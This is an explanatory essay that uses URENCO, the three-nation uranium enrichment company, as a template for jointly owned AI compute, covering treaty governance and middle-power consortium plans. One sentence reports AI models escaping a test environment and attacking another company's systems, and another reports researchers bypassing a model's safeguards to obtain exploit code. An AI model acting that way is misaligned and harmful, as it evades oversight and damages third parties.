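# URENCO as a template for jointly run AI compute

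## Uranium enrichment and the founding of URENCO

URENCO is a uranium enrichment company that Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany set up under the Treaty of Almelo, signed in the Dutch town of Almelo on 4 March 1970. Enrichment turns natural uranium into fuel that most power reactors can use and, if carried much further, into the explosive material of a nuclear weapon. The three governments decided to develop the technology together instead of building three rival industries or relying on the United States for enrichment. The company now has more than a quarter of the world's enrichment capacity, and the same three governments still supervise it. Few other technologies with both a large civilian market and a direct military use have had joint owners from several states for so long, which makes URENCO a possible template for computing facilities that several states would own together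 to build advanced AI.

### What enrichment does

Natural uranium consists almost entirely of two isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with different masses. The lighter one, uranium-235, makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium, but reactors get most of their energy from splitting it. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*, most reactors need fuel with 3–5% uranium-235, while a weapon needs at least 90%. The two isotopes are chemically identical, so commercial plants have separated them by exploiting the difference in mass, which is little more than 1%. A gas centrifuge spins a gaseous uranium compound so fast that the heavier molecules gather near the wall and the lighter ones nearer the axis. One centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so operators connect many of them in a cascade, and the gas passes from one to the next until it reaches the concentration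 of uranium-235 the customer ordered.

The centrifuges that enrich uranium to 5% for fuel can also enrich it further for weapons. A commercial plant is piped and licensed to make fuel, and the World Nuclear Association describes weapons uranium as the product of plants designed to make it. But an operator who wanted weapons material could connect the same centrifuges differently, or feed the product through them again.

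The remaining effort is also smaller than the percentages suggest. The industry measures effort in separative work units (SWU), which depend on how much uranium the plant processes, how far it enriches the product and how much uranium-235 it leaves in the waste, or "tails". A kilogram of uranium in which a fraction *x* is uranium-235 has the value V(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln[*x*/(1 − *x*)]. Separative work is the total value of the product and tails minus the total value of the feed, where each total is the value per kilogram multiplied by the mass. Producing one kilogram of uranium at 5% takes 7.9 SWU if the tails contain 0.25% uranium-235. If the operator lowers the tails to 0.20%, the same kilogram takes 8.9 SWU but needs about a kilogram less of natural uranium, so operators can trade enrichment effort against raw material.

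By this formula, enriching a tonne of natural uranium to 5%, with tails at 0.25%, takes about 770 SWU and yields some 97 kg of reactor fuel. Enriching the same tonne to 90% takes about 1,070 SWU in all and yields about 5 kg. Roughly seven-tenths of the work of making weapons material is therefore done by the time the uranium reaches the level of ordinary reactor fuel. By then the plant has removed most of the uranium-238 and has far less material left to handle. The World Nuclear Association gives this as the reason governments treat enrichment plants as sensitive and place them under tight international supervision.

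A typical 1,000-megawatt reactor needs about 140,000 separative work units (SWU) a year. The same amount of work, starting from natural uranium, would produce around 670 kg of uranium enriched to 90%, and a weapon needs only tens of kilograms. A state that can fuel one large power station from its own centrifuges could in principle enrich enough uranium for a small arsenal.

### Why three states joined

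Before 1970 enrichment was largely confined to the United States and the Soviet Union, according to *URENCO 1970‒2020*, Bannink's critical history of the company. The American government had three plants, built for defence and later used mainly for reactor fuel. As late as 1975 the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, described the United States as the only country that sold enrichment abroad on a large scale. British and French plants could meet little more than domestic demand. The Soviet Union had begun to offer Western Europe and Japan slightly lower prices and easier terms, but West European governments had obvious reasons not to replace dependence on one superpower with dependence on the other. The GAO said the American position brought in export earnings and gave Washington leverage over other countries' nuclear policies, and warned that new suppliers would erode that leverage.

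The centrifuge let Europeans enter the enrichment business. The American plants used gaseous diffusion, an older method that pushes uranium hexafluoride gas through porous membranes and consumes about 2,500 kilowatt-hours per separative work unit (SWU), against about 50 for a modern centrifuge plant. Centrifuge plants are also economic at a smaller size, so an operator can start small and add machines as orders arrive. This suited states that had neither a wartime diffusion complex nor a captive market on the American scale.

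Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany each had its own centrifuge programme. The German one dated from the 1950s. Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* recounts that Gernot Zippe, a centrifuge pioneer, worked on centrifuges in the United States from 1958 to 1960, and that West Germany formed a state company at Jülich in 1964 to industrialise the process. Documents collected by the National Security Archive, a research centre in Washington, show that experts at the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) considered the West German programme around 1960 the "most extensive and most complete" in the world. They were uneasy because the Germans worked openly. The AEC's director of classification feared that a hostile country such as China might one day buy centrifuges on the open market, and in 1960 AEC staff recommended secrecy and safeguards, meaning inspection and accounting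 to keep nuclear material in peaceful use.

Britain's reasons had as much to do with diplomacy as with fuel. *Spinning into Europe* (2002), a study based on official documents of the period, sets the project within the Wilson government's campaign to join the Common Market, the forerunner of the European Union. Britain could offer its prospective partners advanced technology. London also hoped that working only with the Netherlands and West Germany, and so excluding France, would weaken France's leading role in Europe and its ties with Bonn. On this account, the treaty served Britain's diplomatic aims as well as non-proliferation.

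West Germany's position was delicate because it had no nuclear weapons, and an enrichment industry would bring it closer to being able to make them. Dutch communists and their youth organisation, who opposed the treaty, campaigned in 1970 against West German "atomic armament", according to the history of URENCO by WISE International, an anti-nuclear network. Hansard (1972), the British parliamentary record, shows that a member of parliament asked that year whether the collaboration might help non-nuclear powers to acquire weapons.

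Article VI of the treaty obliges the partners to ensure that nothing from the collaboration helps a non-nuclear-weapon state to acquire nuclear weapons. It defines such a state as any that had not exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, "including any State bound by this Agreement", which covered West Germany and the Netherlands but not Britain. Joint ownership gave West Germany a full share in the industry, supervised by a body on which the other two also sat. How much the wish to monitor West Germany influenced them in 1970 is harder to establish than the European motive, but a purely national German plant would certainly have met more resistance.

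### The American order book closes

Four years after the signing, the United States stopped taking long-term enrichment orders. This is a test of the founders' judgement that depending on one supplier was risky, though it happened too late to explain the treaty itself. Its effect on demand was more complicated than customers switching from American plants to European ones.

In May 1973 the AEC, which sold the enrichment, tightened its terms. Customers now had to sign contracts for at least ten years, and had to do so eight years before the first delivery. Those who needed fuel from mid-1978 to mid-1982 had until 30 June 1974 to commit themselves. European utilities at first held back, partly, according to GAO, because they hoped to buy from URENCO or from Eurodif, a French-led consortium planning its own large plant. Shortly before the deadline, the AEC's Brussels office still expected requests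 for only seven European reactors. By the deadline it had requests for 33, ten of them from West Germany. GAO could not fully explain the surge, but it pointed to the oil crisis, which had led governments to speed up their nuclear plans. For the German and British requests, it also pointed to doubts about URENCO, whose building schedule had slipped.

Signed and pending contracts now covered 364,000 megawatts of reactor capacity, but the American plants could serve only about 320,000, even with improvements. The AEC suspended the signing of contracts in mid-1974. "We closed the order book," an official later recalled in a transcript held by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator.

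Customers then saw what it meant to have a single large supplier. Under the AEC's usual rule of first come, first served, Western Europe would have received one standard contract for its 33 requests and Japan 25 for its 27. After consulting the State Department, the AEC took six contracts from Japan and gave five of them to France, West Germany and Spain. It had already signed provisional contracts for reactors in Egypt, Israel and Iran to honour promises by the president, while American utilities were still waiting. Another 45 foreign requests received only offers conditional on American regulators approving the reuse of plutonium as fuel. President Nixon then promised that the United States would meet these needs in any event, though nobody had yet made a firm commitment to build the additional plant that this might require.

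The approaching deadline pulled European customers towards the United States, partly because URENCO was late. The closure then pushed later demand away from it. GAO judged that the uncertainty "may have further encouraged" foreign suppliers. In July 1974 British ministers faced questions about the American curtailment, and Hansard (1974) records that the Council of the European Communities had adopted a resolution on building enrichment capacity within the Community. The founders had been right about the risk, but their joint plant was still under construction and could not yet protect them from it.

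### The treaty and the company

The Treaty of Almelo entered into force on 19 July 1971. Its official text, the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (1971), opens with the parties' aims. They expected rapid growth in nuclear power and wanted a substantial European capacity to fuel it. They also wanted to strengthen technological cooperation and economic integration in Europe. They said they were ready to consider working with other interested countries, as long as this fit their policies against the spread of nuclear weapons.

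To pursue these aims, Article I committed the three states to promoting joint enterprises that would make centrifuges, build enrichment plants and run them commercially. Each state, or a company of its choosing, had the right to an equal interest. The parties also agreed to merge their research and know-how so that the joint enterprises could compete with other sources of enriched uranium. Article III barred each state from exploiting centrifuge enrichment commercially outside the partnership, with limited exceptions for research that the partners had declined to take up.

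URENCO became an English limited company on 31 August 1971, and the British government told parliament in February 1972 that the pooling of technology had gone smoothly since September. The treaty provided for closer government control of major contracts until the enterprises had built an initial capacity of 350 tonnes of separative work a year (350,000 SWU), only enough for two or three large reactors at today's fuel enrichment levels.

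The governments supervise the enterprise through a Joint Committee, in which each founding state has one vote and every decision must be unanimous. The treaty also contains a qualified duty to supply customers in the member states. It included provisions on secrecy, but these did not prevent A.Q. Khan from taking centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan in the 1970s.

### URENCO today

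URENCO is still owned in thirds, as it was at its founding. According to URENCO's *Governance*, the British and Dutch governments each hold one third of the shares through a holding company, and two German utilities, E.ON and RWE, share the last third equally. The German government is therefore a party to the treaty and helps supervise the company, but is not a shareholder. The treaty expressly allowed this by letting states nominate commercial entities in their place. The company's board and management run daily operations, and the supervising governments have no part in them. Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), which URENCO and the French company Orano own equally, now develops and manufactures the centrifuges.

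URENCO has plants at Capenhurst in England, Almelo in the Netherlands, Gronau in Germany and Eunice in New Mexico. Its *Annual report and accounts 2025* gives their combined capacity at the end of 2025 as 17.2 million SWU a year. That is enough for about 120 reactors of 1,000 megawatts and is about fifty times the treaty's initial target. The company had over 2,700 employees, more than 50 customers in over 20 countries, and revenue of €2.1 billion. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *URENCO enrichment capacity expansion plans* (2026) puts capacity at about 5.1 million SWU for Almelo and 4.9 million for Eunice, though URENCO's own figure for Eunice is 4.3 million.

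Capacity is the best available measure of market share, though it is not the same as sales. The World Nuclear Association's table, drawn from a 2023 report, gives a projected world total of 62.9 million SWU a year for 2025. URENCO's actual capacity is about 27% of that total. Russia's Rosatom is well ahead with 27.1 million SWU, while China's CNNC has about 10 million and Orano 7.5 million. In 2004, when France bought into the centrifuge business, the European Commission's *Areva/Urenco/ETC JV* (2004) put URENCO's share of world capacity at only about 12%.

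The company is expanding again, chiefly because Western customers have been turning away from Russian supply since the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. URENCO's *Half year 2026 unaudited financial results* (2026) gives a total of 4.6 million SWU of new capacity by 2036, most of it in the United States. World Nuclear News' *Milestone for Urenco USA expansion project* (2026) reported that six of the eight cascades in a 700,000 SWU extension at Eunice were running by October 2026. The company also plans a 2.1 million SWU plant there, to start production in 2032. Almelo is to gain 1.5 million SWU by about 2030, which leaves roughly 300,000 for Gronau. At Capenhurst, URENCO is preparing a facility for uranium enriched to just under 20%, which some new reactor designs need. The British government is helping to fund that project, but long-term customer contracts support most of the expansion. The order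 book grew from €21.3 billion to €27.3 billion in the six months to June 2026, and the company attributes part of the new demand to electricity for data centres and AI.

In 1970 Europeans worried about depending on the United States for enrichment, but the United States now depends partly on URENCO. URENCO's plant at Eunice is the only commercial enrichment plant in the country, and Urenco USA (2026) puts its capacity at about a third of American demand. According to figures in POWER's *America's Only Commercial Uranium Enricher Is Privately Building a New Plant*, American reactor owners bought 19% of their enrichment from domestic sources in 2024 and another 31% from the Netherlands, Britain and Germany combined. World Nuclear News' *Urenco breaks ground for new enrichment capacity* (2026) reports that the US energy secretary attended the groundbreaking ceremony for URENCO's expansion at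 Eunice in August 2026.

### The question for AI

In AI, the closest equivalent to enrichment capacity is compute, the processing capacity that developers use to train and run models. Large amounts of compute come from clusters, which are sets of AI chips connected so that they can work on one task. Training uses large quantities of data to adjust a model's internal numbers until the model performs well. The resulting numbers are the model weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough compute can run the model. Frontier models, which are among the most capable of their time, require very large and expensive clusters to train. A state without such a cluster must buy access from foreign companies, much as European utilities once had to buy enrichment from the AEC. Could several states instead own AI compute together, as the British and Dutch governments and the German utilities own enrichment,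 with a secure share for each member and common control over the most dangerous uses?

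## Plans for jointly owned AI compute and what members would own

The question became more urgent in June 2026, when a US government order led Anthropic, an American AI company, to switch off its two newest models for customers everywhere. Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of organisations for defending software against attack.

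Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from accessing either model inside or outside the United States. Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* that night that the Commerce Department had used national security export controls. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users, including Americans.

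The government's letter did not specify the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic says that several weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could do the same. The company had an interest in playing down the finding, though it also trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and the commerce secretary confirmed this, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Both models were available again on 1 July.

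The episode resembles the closing of the American enrichment order book in 1974, but it was more abrupt. The 1974 closure affected fuel that customers would need years later, while the 2026 order took only hours to withdraw a service that people were already using. Utilities can also stockpile enriched uranium, whereas customers who reach a model over the internet have no reserve if the supplier disconnects it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls on AI models in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Europe's losses included access to Mythos 5, which the EU's cybersecurity agency and NATO had gained only that month, according to *Access is Not Safety* by Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, two researchers connected with Uppsala University.

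### Four plans

Proposals for joint ownership were circulating well before the June order. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that the United States, its allies and leading companies form a partnership to train frontier models. Three later plans leave out the United States. Tan, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Airbus for AI*, would merge the existing efforts of middle powers (mid-sized economies such as Canada, Japan and the larger European states) into one company modelled on Airbus. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, call similar states "bridge powers" and argue that together they could reach the frontier. Leicht (2026), writing in *The Moonshot* days after the June order, sets out what a serious attempt would require but doubts that governments would make one.

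| Plan | Members | Cost | Legal form | What members pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | United States with allies in Europe, East Asia and the Commonwealth, plus companies | Hundreds of billions of dollars by about 2030 | Public-private partnership led by Washington | Money, chips, talent, data, energy |
| Tan and colleagues | Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, Britain and others, starting with four laboratories | About $2 billion for one leading model, not attempted at first | "Public AI Company" linking one or more bodies from each country | Model building, compute, expertise, brand and product |
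| Abecassis and colleagues | Mid-sized economies outside the United States and China | $6.6 billion for one leading training run in 2028 and $20.6 billion for a leading cluster | Left to the founding members | Compute, talent, data |
| Leicht | EU, Canada and Australia, with Britain, Japan and South Korea invited | About $500 billion over four years | Company run on private lines and owned mainly by the member states | Public money, compute, existing AI companies, talent |

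Abecassis and colleagues argue for pooling on the grounds that training costs the same whether the finished model serves one country or twenty, so a group can afford a model that none of its members could justify alone. The cost of running a model rises with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own use. They projected the cost of the leading training run by starting at $480 million in 2025 and multiplying by 2.4 each year, a method they warn has significant limitations. The projection also leaves out salaries, and a developer that wants to stay at the frontier has to pay for repeated runs and many failed experiments.

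Leicht's figure differs from theirs mostly because he prices a whole organisation over four years. The largest item is $275–300 billion for about 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips, which would draw 5–6 gigawatts, and the data centres to house them. Staff would cost $65 billion, partly because the project would have to match the shares that American laboratories give their researchers. Another $80 billion would go towards keeping the support of voters and host regions, through measures such as subsidised electricity. Buying existing companies would cost $25 billion, as would renting compute until the new clusters were ready. Energy and access to foreign AI agents would cost about $16 billion more. These items total roughly $490–510 billion. Leicht says he is no expert on chips or data centres and claims only to have the right order of magnitude.

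European governments have committed far less. *Middle power AI agency* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, reports that the European Commission opened a tender on 30 July 2026 for up to seven "gigafactories", very large AI data centres. The EU and national governments would contribute up to €10 billion and hope to attract at least €20 billion of private money. Together, that is about 7% of Leicht's budget. Abecassis and colleagues had expected five gigafactories with over 100,000 chips each by 2027, which now looks optimistic. Brookings thinks Europe could borrow much more, but changes to the EU's own revenue need every member's agreement, and opponents would probably challenge new joint borrowing in court.

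The plans also differ on whether a smaller effort would be worth making. Leicht thinks a project that falls short of the frontier would fail at its purpose. Abecassis and colleagues reply in effect that even an unsuccessful attempt would leave behind trained people, data and infrastructure, and they point to DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France, which came fairly close to the frontier on much smaller budgets. Leicht objects that the low costs quoted for Chinese models cover only the final training run. They leave out the experiments before it, the increasingly expensive training after it, and the compute that a laboratory's own AI agents use to help with research.

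URENCO's founders could begin small, because a small enrichment plant makes the same product as a large one. A small cluster can run existing models and train modest ones, but it cannot match a cluster ten times its size at frontier training unless its operators have much better methods. Belfield proposes working in stages to try to recover some of the advantage of starting small. The project would begin with a pilot and make a new investment decision for each generation of chips, which would limit what members lose if they stop. But even the pilot would need a world-leading cluster.

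None of the four plans takes URENCO as its model. Abecassis and colleagues cite Airbus, the particle physics laboratory CERN, the fusion project ITER, the satellite organisation Intelsat and the Human Genome Project. Tan and colleagues build on Airbus, and Leicht borrows Airbus's pattern of state ownership. Belfield considers CERN a poor fit because its research has little military use and its members can include rivals. He prefers the American F-35 fighter programme, in which allies contribute money and receive technology and aircraft according to their tier. URENCO would meet his objection to CERN, since its technology has both civilian and military uses. Its owners hold equal thirds, unlike the tiered F-35 partners. Anyone using URENCO as a template for AI would have to work from the Treaty of Almelo and the company's history.

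### Shares, chips, weights and know-how

An AI consortium's assets would differ from URENCO's plants and centrifuge business, and the plans divide them in different ways.

In Leicht's version, governments would pay most of the early costs in exchange for shares, and could later sell part of the company to private investors. A member that left early would lose what it had put in. Leicht includes this rule because he expects the US government to tempt members away one at a time, with offers such as data-centre investment and exemptions from export controls. States outside the core group could buy guaranteed access to the models but would not receive full votes.

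Ownership shares do not determine who physically controls the chips. Leicht would place clusters in several member countries, chosen for their power supply and how fast they can build. Belfield would put them in the United States, protected by its national security agencies, and expects the US government to make the final decisions after consulting its partners. Under this plan, allies would help pay for clusters that the US government guards and controls. Belfield argues that allies would still have influence because they could raise objections and withdraw their contributions. However, a member that withdrew probably could not take its share of the machines with it.

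Members would most want the weights. Abecassis and colleagues let the founders choose whether to license a finished model, run it centrally for all members or release it openly. Tan and colleagues imagine a shared base model that national companies adapt to their own languages and needs, so that each country owns and runs its own version. In Belfield's plan, users could send requests to a central facility that keeps the weights, or the partnership could transfer the weights to a licensed organisation in each country. He compares the transfer to a central enrichment plant that ships reactor fuel to power stations under inspection, which is as close as his plan comes to URENCO. The comparison is weakened by the fact that a reactor uses up its fuel, while a recipient can run the weights indefinitely and copy them.

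Know-how may be worth more than any particular model, because it lets a developer build the next one. Abecassis and colleagues note that frontier laboratories protect their methods mainly as trade secrets, because a patent would reveal them. They want any agreement to protect what members bring and to ensure that members share the secrets they develop together. URENCO's founders made a comparable bargain when they pooled their centrifuge research, but each had a substantial programme to contribute.

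### What the founders had and an AI consortium would lack

Today's middle powers are in much the same position as West European governments were around 1970, buying from a leading supplier whose government can change the terms. According to the *Blueprint*, the United States had compute equal to about 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips in October 2025, while the other G7 countries together had 79,000, or about 7% as much. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey expect a substantial gap between Europe and the United States to remain through 2030.

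As producers, the members of an AI consortium would be much worse placed than URENCO's founders, who could build centrifuges from their own designs. The consortium would have to buy its most important machines from American companies. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge in their notes that "sufficient computing power" means American-made chips in practice, and that their timetable assumes continued access to them. They add that ending this dependence would take a parallel investment in chipmaking.

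Forty-four companies and organisations back Japan's Noetra project, and Japanese industry has strong robotics and manufacturing data to offer it. But Brookings reports that its cluster will use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which leaves it exposed to American jurisdiction. Washington could attach licence conditions to chips, tighten the rules on how customers may use them, or press allies through their security ties. American rules already cover some chipmaking equipment that foreign companies produce with American technology.

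Leicht finds it hard to believe that a government which restricts frontier models would freely allow chip exports to a project designed to build such models elsewhere. He gives three reasons why it might. Nvidia wants more customers and has influence in Washington, chips are harder to portray as dangerous than models are, and American officials might not believe that the project could succeed. The third reason would no longer apply once the project began to work.

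Chips that a consortium already owned would keep running after an export ban, much as centrifuges would. The ban would hurt the consortium mainly by stopping it from buying the next generation, which matters more in AI than it did in enrichment because the frontier advances so quickly. Abecassis and colleagues assume that the cost of a leading cluster nearly doubles each year, and Belfield expects members to face the decision to buy a new one every one to two years. A stockpile would therefore protect the members' existing services for some time but would not keep them at the frontier.

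The owners might not keep full control even of the chips they have. Belfield describes a proposed safety feature that would slow or stop a chip unless another party regularly renewed its digital approval. The feature is meant to make smuggled chips useless, but members of a joint project could use a related design to ensure that no training run starts without everyone's consent. However, if only the supplier's government issued the approvals, it could slow or stop chips that the consortium owned.

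The consortium would also begin with less know-how than URENCO's founders had. Abecassis and colleagues note that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. This figure overstates the middle powers' expertise, since it includes people who were born there but now work for American laboratories. Leicht would recruit such people at American pay rates, and says that their knowledge of their former employers' methods is part of what he would be paying for. He expects this opportunity to shrink as laboratories divide their secrets among smaller teams and rely more on AI agents. The project would need such agents before it could build its own, and he budgets $3 billion to rent them, mostly from the companies it would be trying to catch up with.

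### Chip leverage, open models and distributed training

Supporters of a joint project have a response to the threat of a US export ban, because American chip companies also depend on foreign suppliers. They design the leading AI chips, but production requires lithography machines from the Netherlands, factories in Taiwan, and memory and materials from South Korea and Japan. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", in which the project's members would withhold the machines and materials that American AI needs if the United States blocked chip sales to the project. He hopes the threat would lead Nvidia to advocate for the project in Washington. The members would ask only to keep buying chips, and the United States could agree without giving up much as long as it believed it was well ahead.

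This reply is weaker than it looks. Leicht expects the EU, Canada and Australia to join first. That group would have the Netherlands' lithography machines, but not South Korea's memory chips or Taiwan's chip factories. The United States could cut off the group's supply of new chips at once, but if the group withheld lithography machines, factories that already have them could keep producing for some time. Belfield sees similar leverage in a rival allied project without the United States, but he doubts that East Asian governments would risk American protection against China to join it. Leicht admits that the shield would consume bargaining power that members could otherwise use to secure access. Brookings advises against presenting supply-chain positions as a means of pressure at all, because doing so would invite the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid. It prefers to treat mutual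 dependence as a reason for both sides to show restraint.

Another option is to rely on open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. No government can disconnect a copy that a user runs on its own computers. Brookings recommends keeping such models as a fallback, and notes that cheap Chinese ones weaken the commercial case for building another general-purpose model. Abecassis and colleagues accept that open models are good enough for many purposes, and estimate that they trail closed models by about three months for some capabilities and by more than six months overall. They see two risks in depending on open models. Some licences restrict use, as Meta's Llama licence does for most military purposes, and governments may prevent the release of future models that could help an attacker. Open weights therefore protect a country's access to current models better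 than to future ones. Open models also need compute to run, which gives states a reason to own a cluster even if they never train a frontier model.

Distributed training addresses a different obstacle, which is finding enough power in one place. In conventional training, thousands of chips work on different batches of data and combine their corrections to the weights after every small step. This requires extremely fast connections, so developers put the chips close together and need an enormous power supply in one area. Newer methods let each site work alone for many steps before it exchanges corrections with the others, so slower links between countries can be enough. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey summarise a RAND report that one of them co-wrote, which found that these techniques have matured quickly since 2023 and allow data centres in different countries to work on the same training run.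 In principle, members could combine more chips and electricity than any single European site could supply.

Nobody has yet demonstrated the newest distributed training techniques at the scale of the largest frontier models. Distributed training also lets Europe combine its compute but doesn't increase the total. Belfield cites an experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train across separate sites. He also warns that spreading the work makes it harder to protect secrets and carry out inspections.

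Spreading the chips across several sites would still suit joint ownership in one respect, because each member could keep its share on its own territory. URENCO's plants are also in several countries, but each can fill orders without the others. Sites that share a training run depend on one another until it ends, so a government that withdrew its chips halfway through would delay the model for everyone.

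### The case for negotiated access

The alternative is to keep using American models and bargain for more secure access to them. Leicht estimated the cost of the joint project and still considers this the best course for now. Countries would sign access agreements, attract American investment and make American companies dependent on their markets and suppliers. They could spend the money they saved on helping their own industries use AI well, which may bring more economic benefit than producing another model. Leicht's argument against half measures also supports this course. A second-rate substitute would be unnecessary if American models remained available and inadequate if Washington reserved the best ones for itself.

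The events of June partly support this view. The suspension lasted less than three weeks, and Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout. American customers lost access too, which gave Washington a domestic reason to settle it quickly. A joint project could also lose its members goodwill in Washington. According to Brookings, Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter warning that membership of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains, was incompatible with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with Washington's. The immediate target was a Chinese organisation, and Reuters could not establish whether the letter would go out, but its wording was broad enough to cover a middle-power project.

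A contract with an AI company would not have helped a foreign customer in June, because the order bound the company. Secure access would require a commitment from the US government. Such commitments can matter, as the president's promises of fuel to Egypt, Israel and Iran did in 1974. But they depend on the administration in office, and Leicht doubts that economic interest or mutual dependence would restrain the current one.

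Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey object that even a customer with a reliable promise has no say in how a developer trains and tests its models, or in how fast it proceeds. They point to July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked another company's systems. Joint owners could insist on different priorities, though the researchers concede that joint ownership would not by itself make a developer cautious.

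States have options between building a $500 billion laboratory and relying completely on American services. Brookings suggests that middle powers share the parts of AI that need scale, including compute and some large training runs, while still buying from American suppliers. A jointly owned cluster that ran open-weight or licensed models for hospitals, power grids and public agencies would be closer to URENCO than a frontier laboratory would, since its main business would be supplying a service its members need. It could not have replaced Mythos 5 in June, and it would still run on imported chips, but its members could have kept essential services running on models that no foreign government could withdraw overnight.

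## Equal votes and unanimous decisions

States that jointly own a compute cluster must agree on who decides how it may be used. Under Articles I and II of the Treaty of Almelo, URENCO's three founding governments are entitled to equal interests in the joint enterprises and have equal votes in the Joint Committee, whose decisions must be unanimous. The chair passes to a different government each year, and the three split the committee's costs equally. A government's vote does not depend on how many centrifuges are on its territory or how much enrichment its utilities buy.

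### What the Joint Committee controls

The committee controls most of the ways centrifuge technology could leave the three countries. It must approve any transfer of information from the collaboration, any licence to use that information abroad, and any export of equipment or enriched uranium. It settles questions about safeguards and secrecy. It also approves the sites of major installations and the composition of the joint enterprises, including changes of ownership. Under Article II it can issue directives that the enterprises must carry out. In June 1979, for example, it asked URENCO to review its security procedures, according to Hansard (1979).

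The committee can only advise on agreements to collaborate with other countries. The three governments must conclude these jointly, as they later did with the United States and France. All three must also accept any amendment to the treaty in writing.

Unanimity makes it easier to prevent a new step than to reverse an old one. One government can block an export that needs approval. But a directive to stop something the company is already allowed to do also needs all three votes, so a government that changes its mind has to persuade the other two.

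### What the company decides

URENCO's board, which approves strategy, budgets and major investments, makes business decisions by majority vote. The Dutch finance minister described the arrangement in written answers to parliament, published in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2020). The board has a chief executive, a finance director, an independent chair and six non-executive directors. Each of the three shareholders appoints two of the non-executive directors, who cannot block a decision by themselves.

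The Dutch finance ministry manages the government's shares in URENCO, while the economic affairs ministry sits on the Joint Committee with help from the foreign ministry. The committee usually meets twice a year and never jointly with the shareholders. URENCO signs its own contracts, but it needs export licences and must stay within the committee's limits for safeguards, security and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

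This separation lets URENCO operate without asking three governments about every order, but it makes responsibility hard to trace. Dutch members of parliament asked whether the Netherlands had declined to veto a contract to send depleted uranium, the material left over from enrichment, to Russia. The minister replied that the committee's deliberations and votes were confidential. Its rules of procedure are not public either, and he said shareholders do not normally see the company's contracts. Parliament could therefore confirm that the Netherlands had a veto but could not find out how its representative had voted.

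The company had less control in its early years. According to WISE International, each enrichment plant was more or less national until 1993, and URENCO Ltd was a joint sales organisation. The company took ownership of the plants in a reorganisation that year. During the disputes of the 1970s, each government therefore had a national industrial partner it might have used to act alone.

### Disputes and withdrawal

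Under Article VIII, a dispute between the governments about the meaning or application of the treaty goes first to the Joint Committee, and then to the governments themselves. If they fail to settle it, any government involved can demand arbitration. In a dispute between two governments, each appoints one arbitrator, and these two choose a chairman. If all three governments are involved, the two on the same side appoint one arbitrator together. The arbitrators decide by majority, and nobody can appeal. A government cannot stall by refusing to appoint an arbitrator, because another party can ask the president of the European Court of Human Rights to appoint one.

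However, any other party to the treaty can prevent arbitration by objecting on security grounds. The article sets no test for such an objection, and a government could easily find a reason to object because the industry relies on classified technology. Arbitration also seems poorly suited to an ordinary deadlock, because arbitrators can rule on what the treaty means but the article does not let them approve an export that one government considers unwise.

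A dissatisfied government can leave by giving one year's notice under Article XV, but only once the treaty has been in force for ten years, so the first possible date for notice was in July 1981. The governments must then negotiate the consequences. The treaty does not specify what the departing state would receive for its share or who would keep the plants. It requires terms for dividing assets and liabilities only if all three governments agree to end the treaty.

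In either case, Article XVII keeps the rules on secrecy, safeguards and nuclear weapons in force until the parties make suitable new arrangements. A departing government would still know how to build centrifuges but would have no right to publish the designs or help another state use them for weapons.

According to WISE International, the prevailing view was that the whole treaty would end if one state left, so threats to leave became a way to force decisions. The right to withdraw can therefore weaken the veto, because a government that blocks its partners has to consider whether they might leave.

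### The dispute over Brazil

In June 1975 West Germany agreed to build eight nuclear power stations in Brazil over 15 years and to transfer the technology for the whole fuel cycle, including enrichment. Brazil had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which commits states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them. It wanted URENCO's centrifuges, but the Netherlands and Britain vetoed their export, according to Bandarra's *From Bonn with love*. West Germany instead offered the jet nozzle, an experimental enrichment method it had developed at Karlsruhe. The veto kept centrifuge technology out of the deal, but it could not stop West Germany from selling a different enrichment technology.

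The partners found it harder to agree on fuel. Brazil wanted URENCO to supply enriched uranium for the reactors Angra II and III until it could enrich its own. The Dutch government at first refused unless Brazil joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Dutch were concerned about the spent fuel, because reprocessing it separates out plutonium, which can also be used as a nuclear explosive. India had made its 1974 test device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

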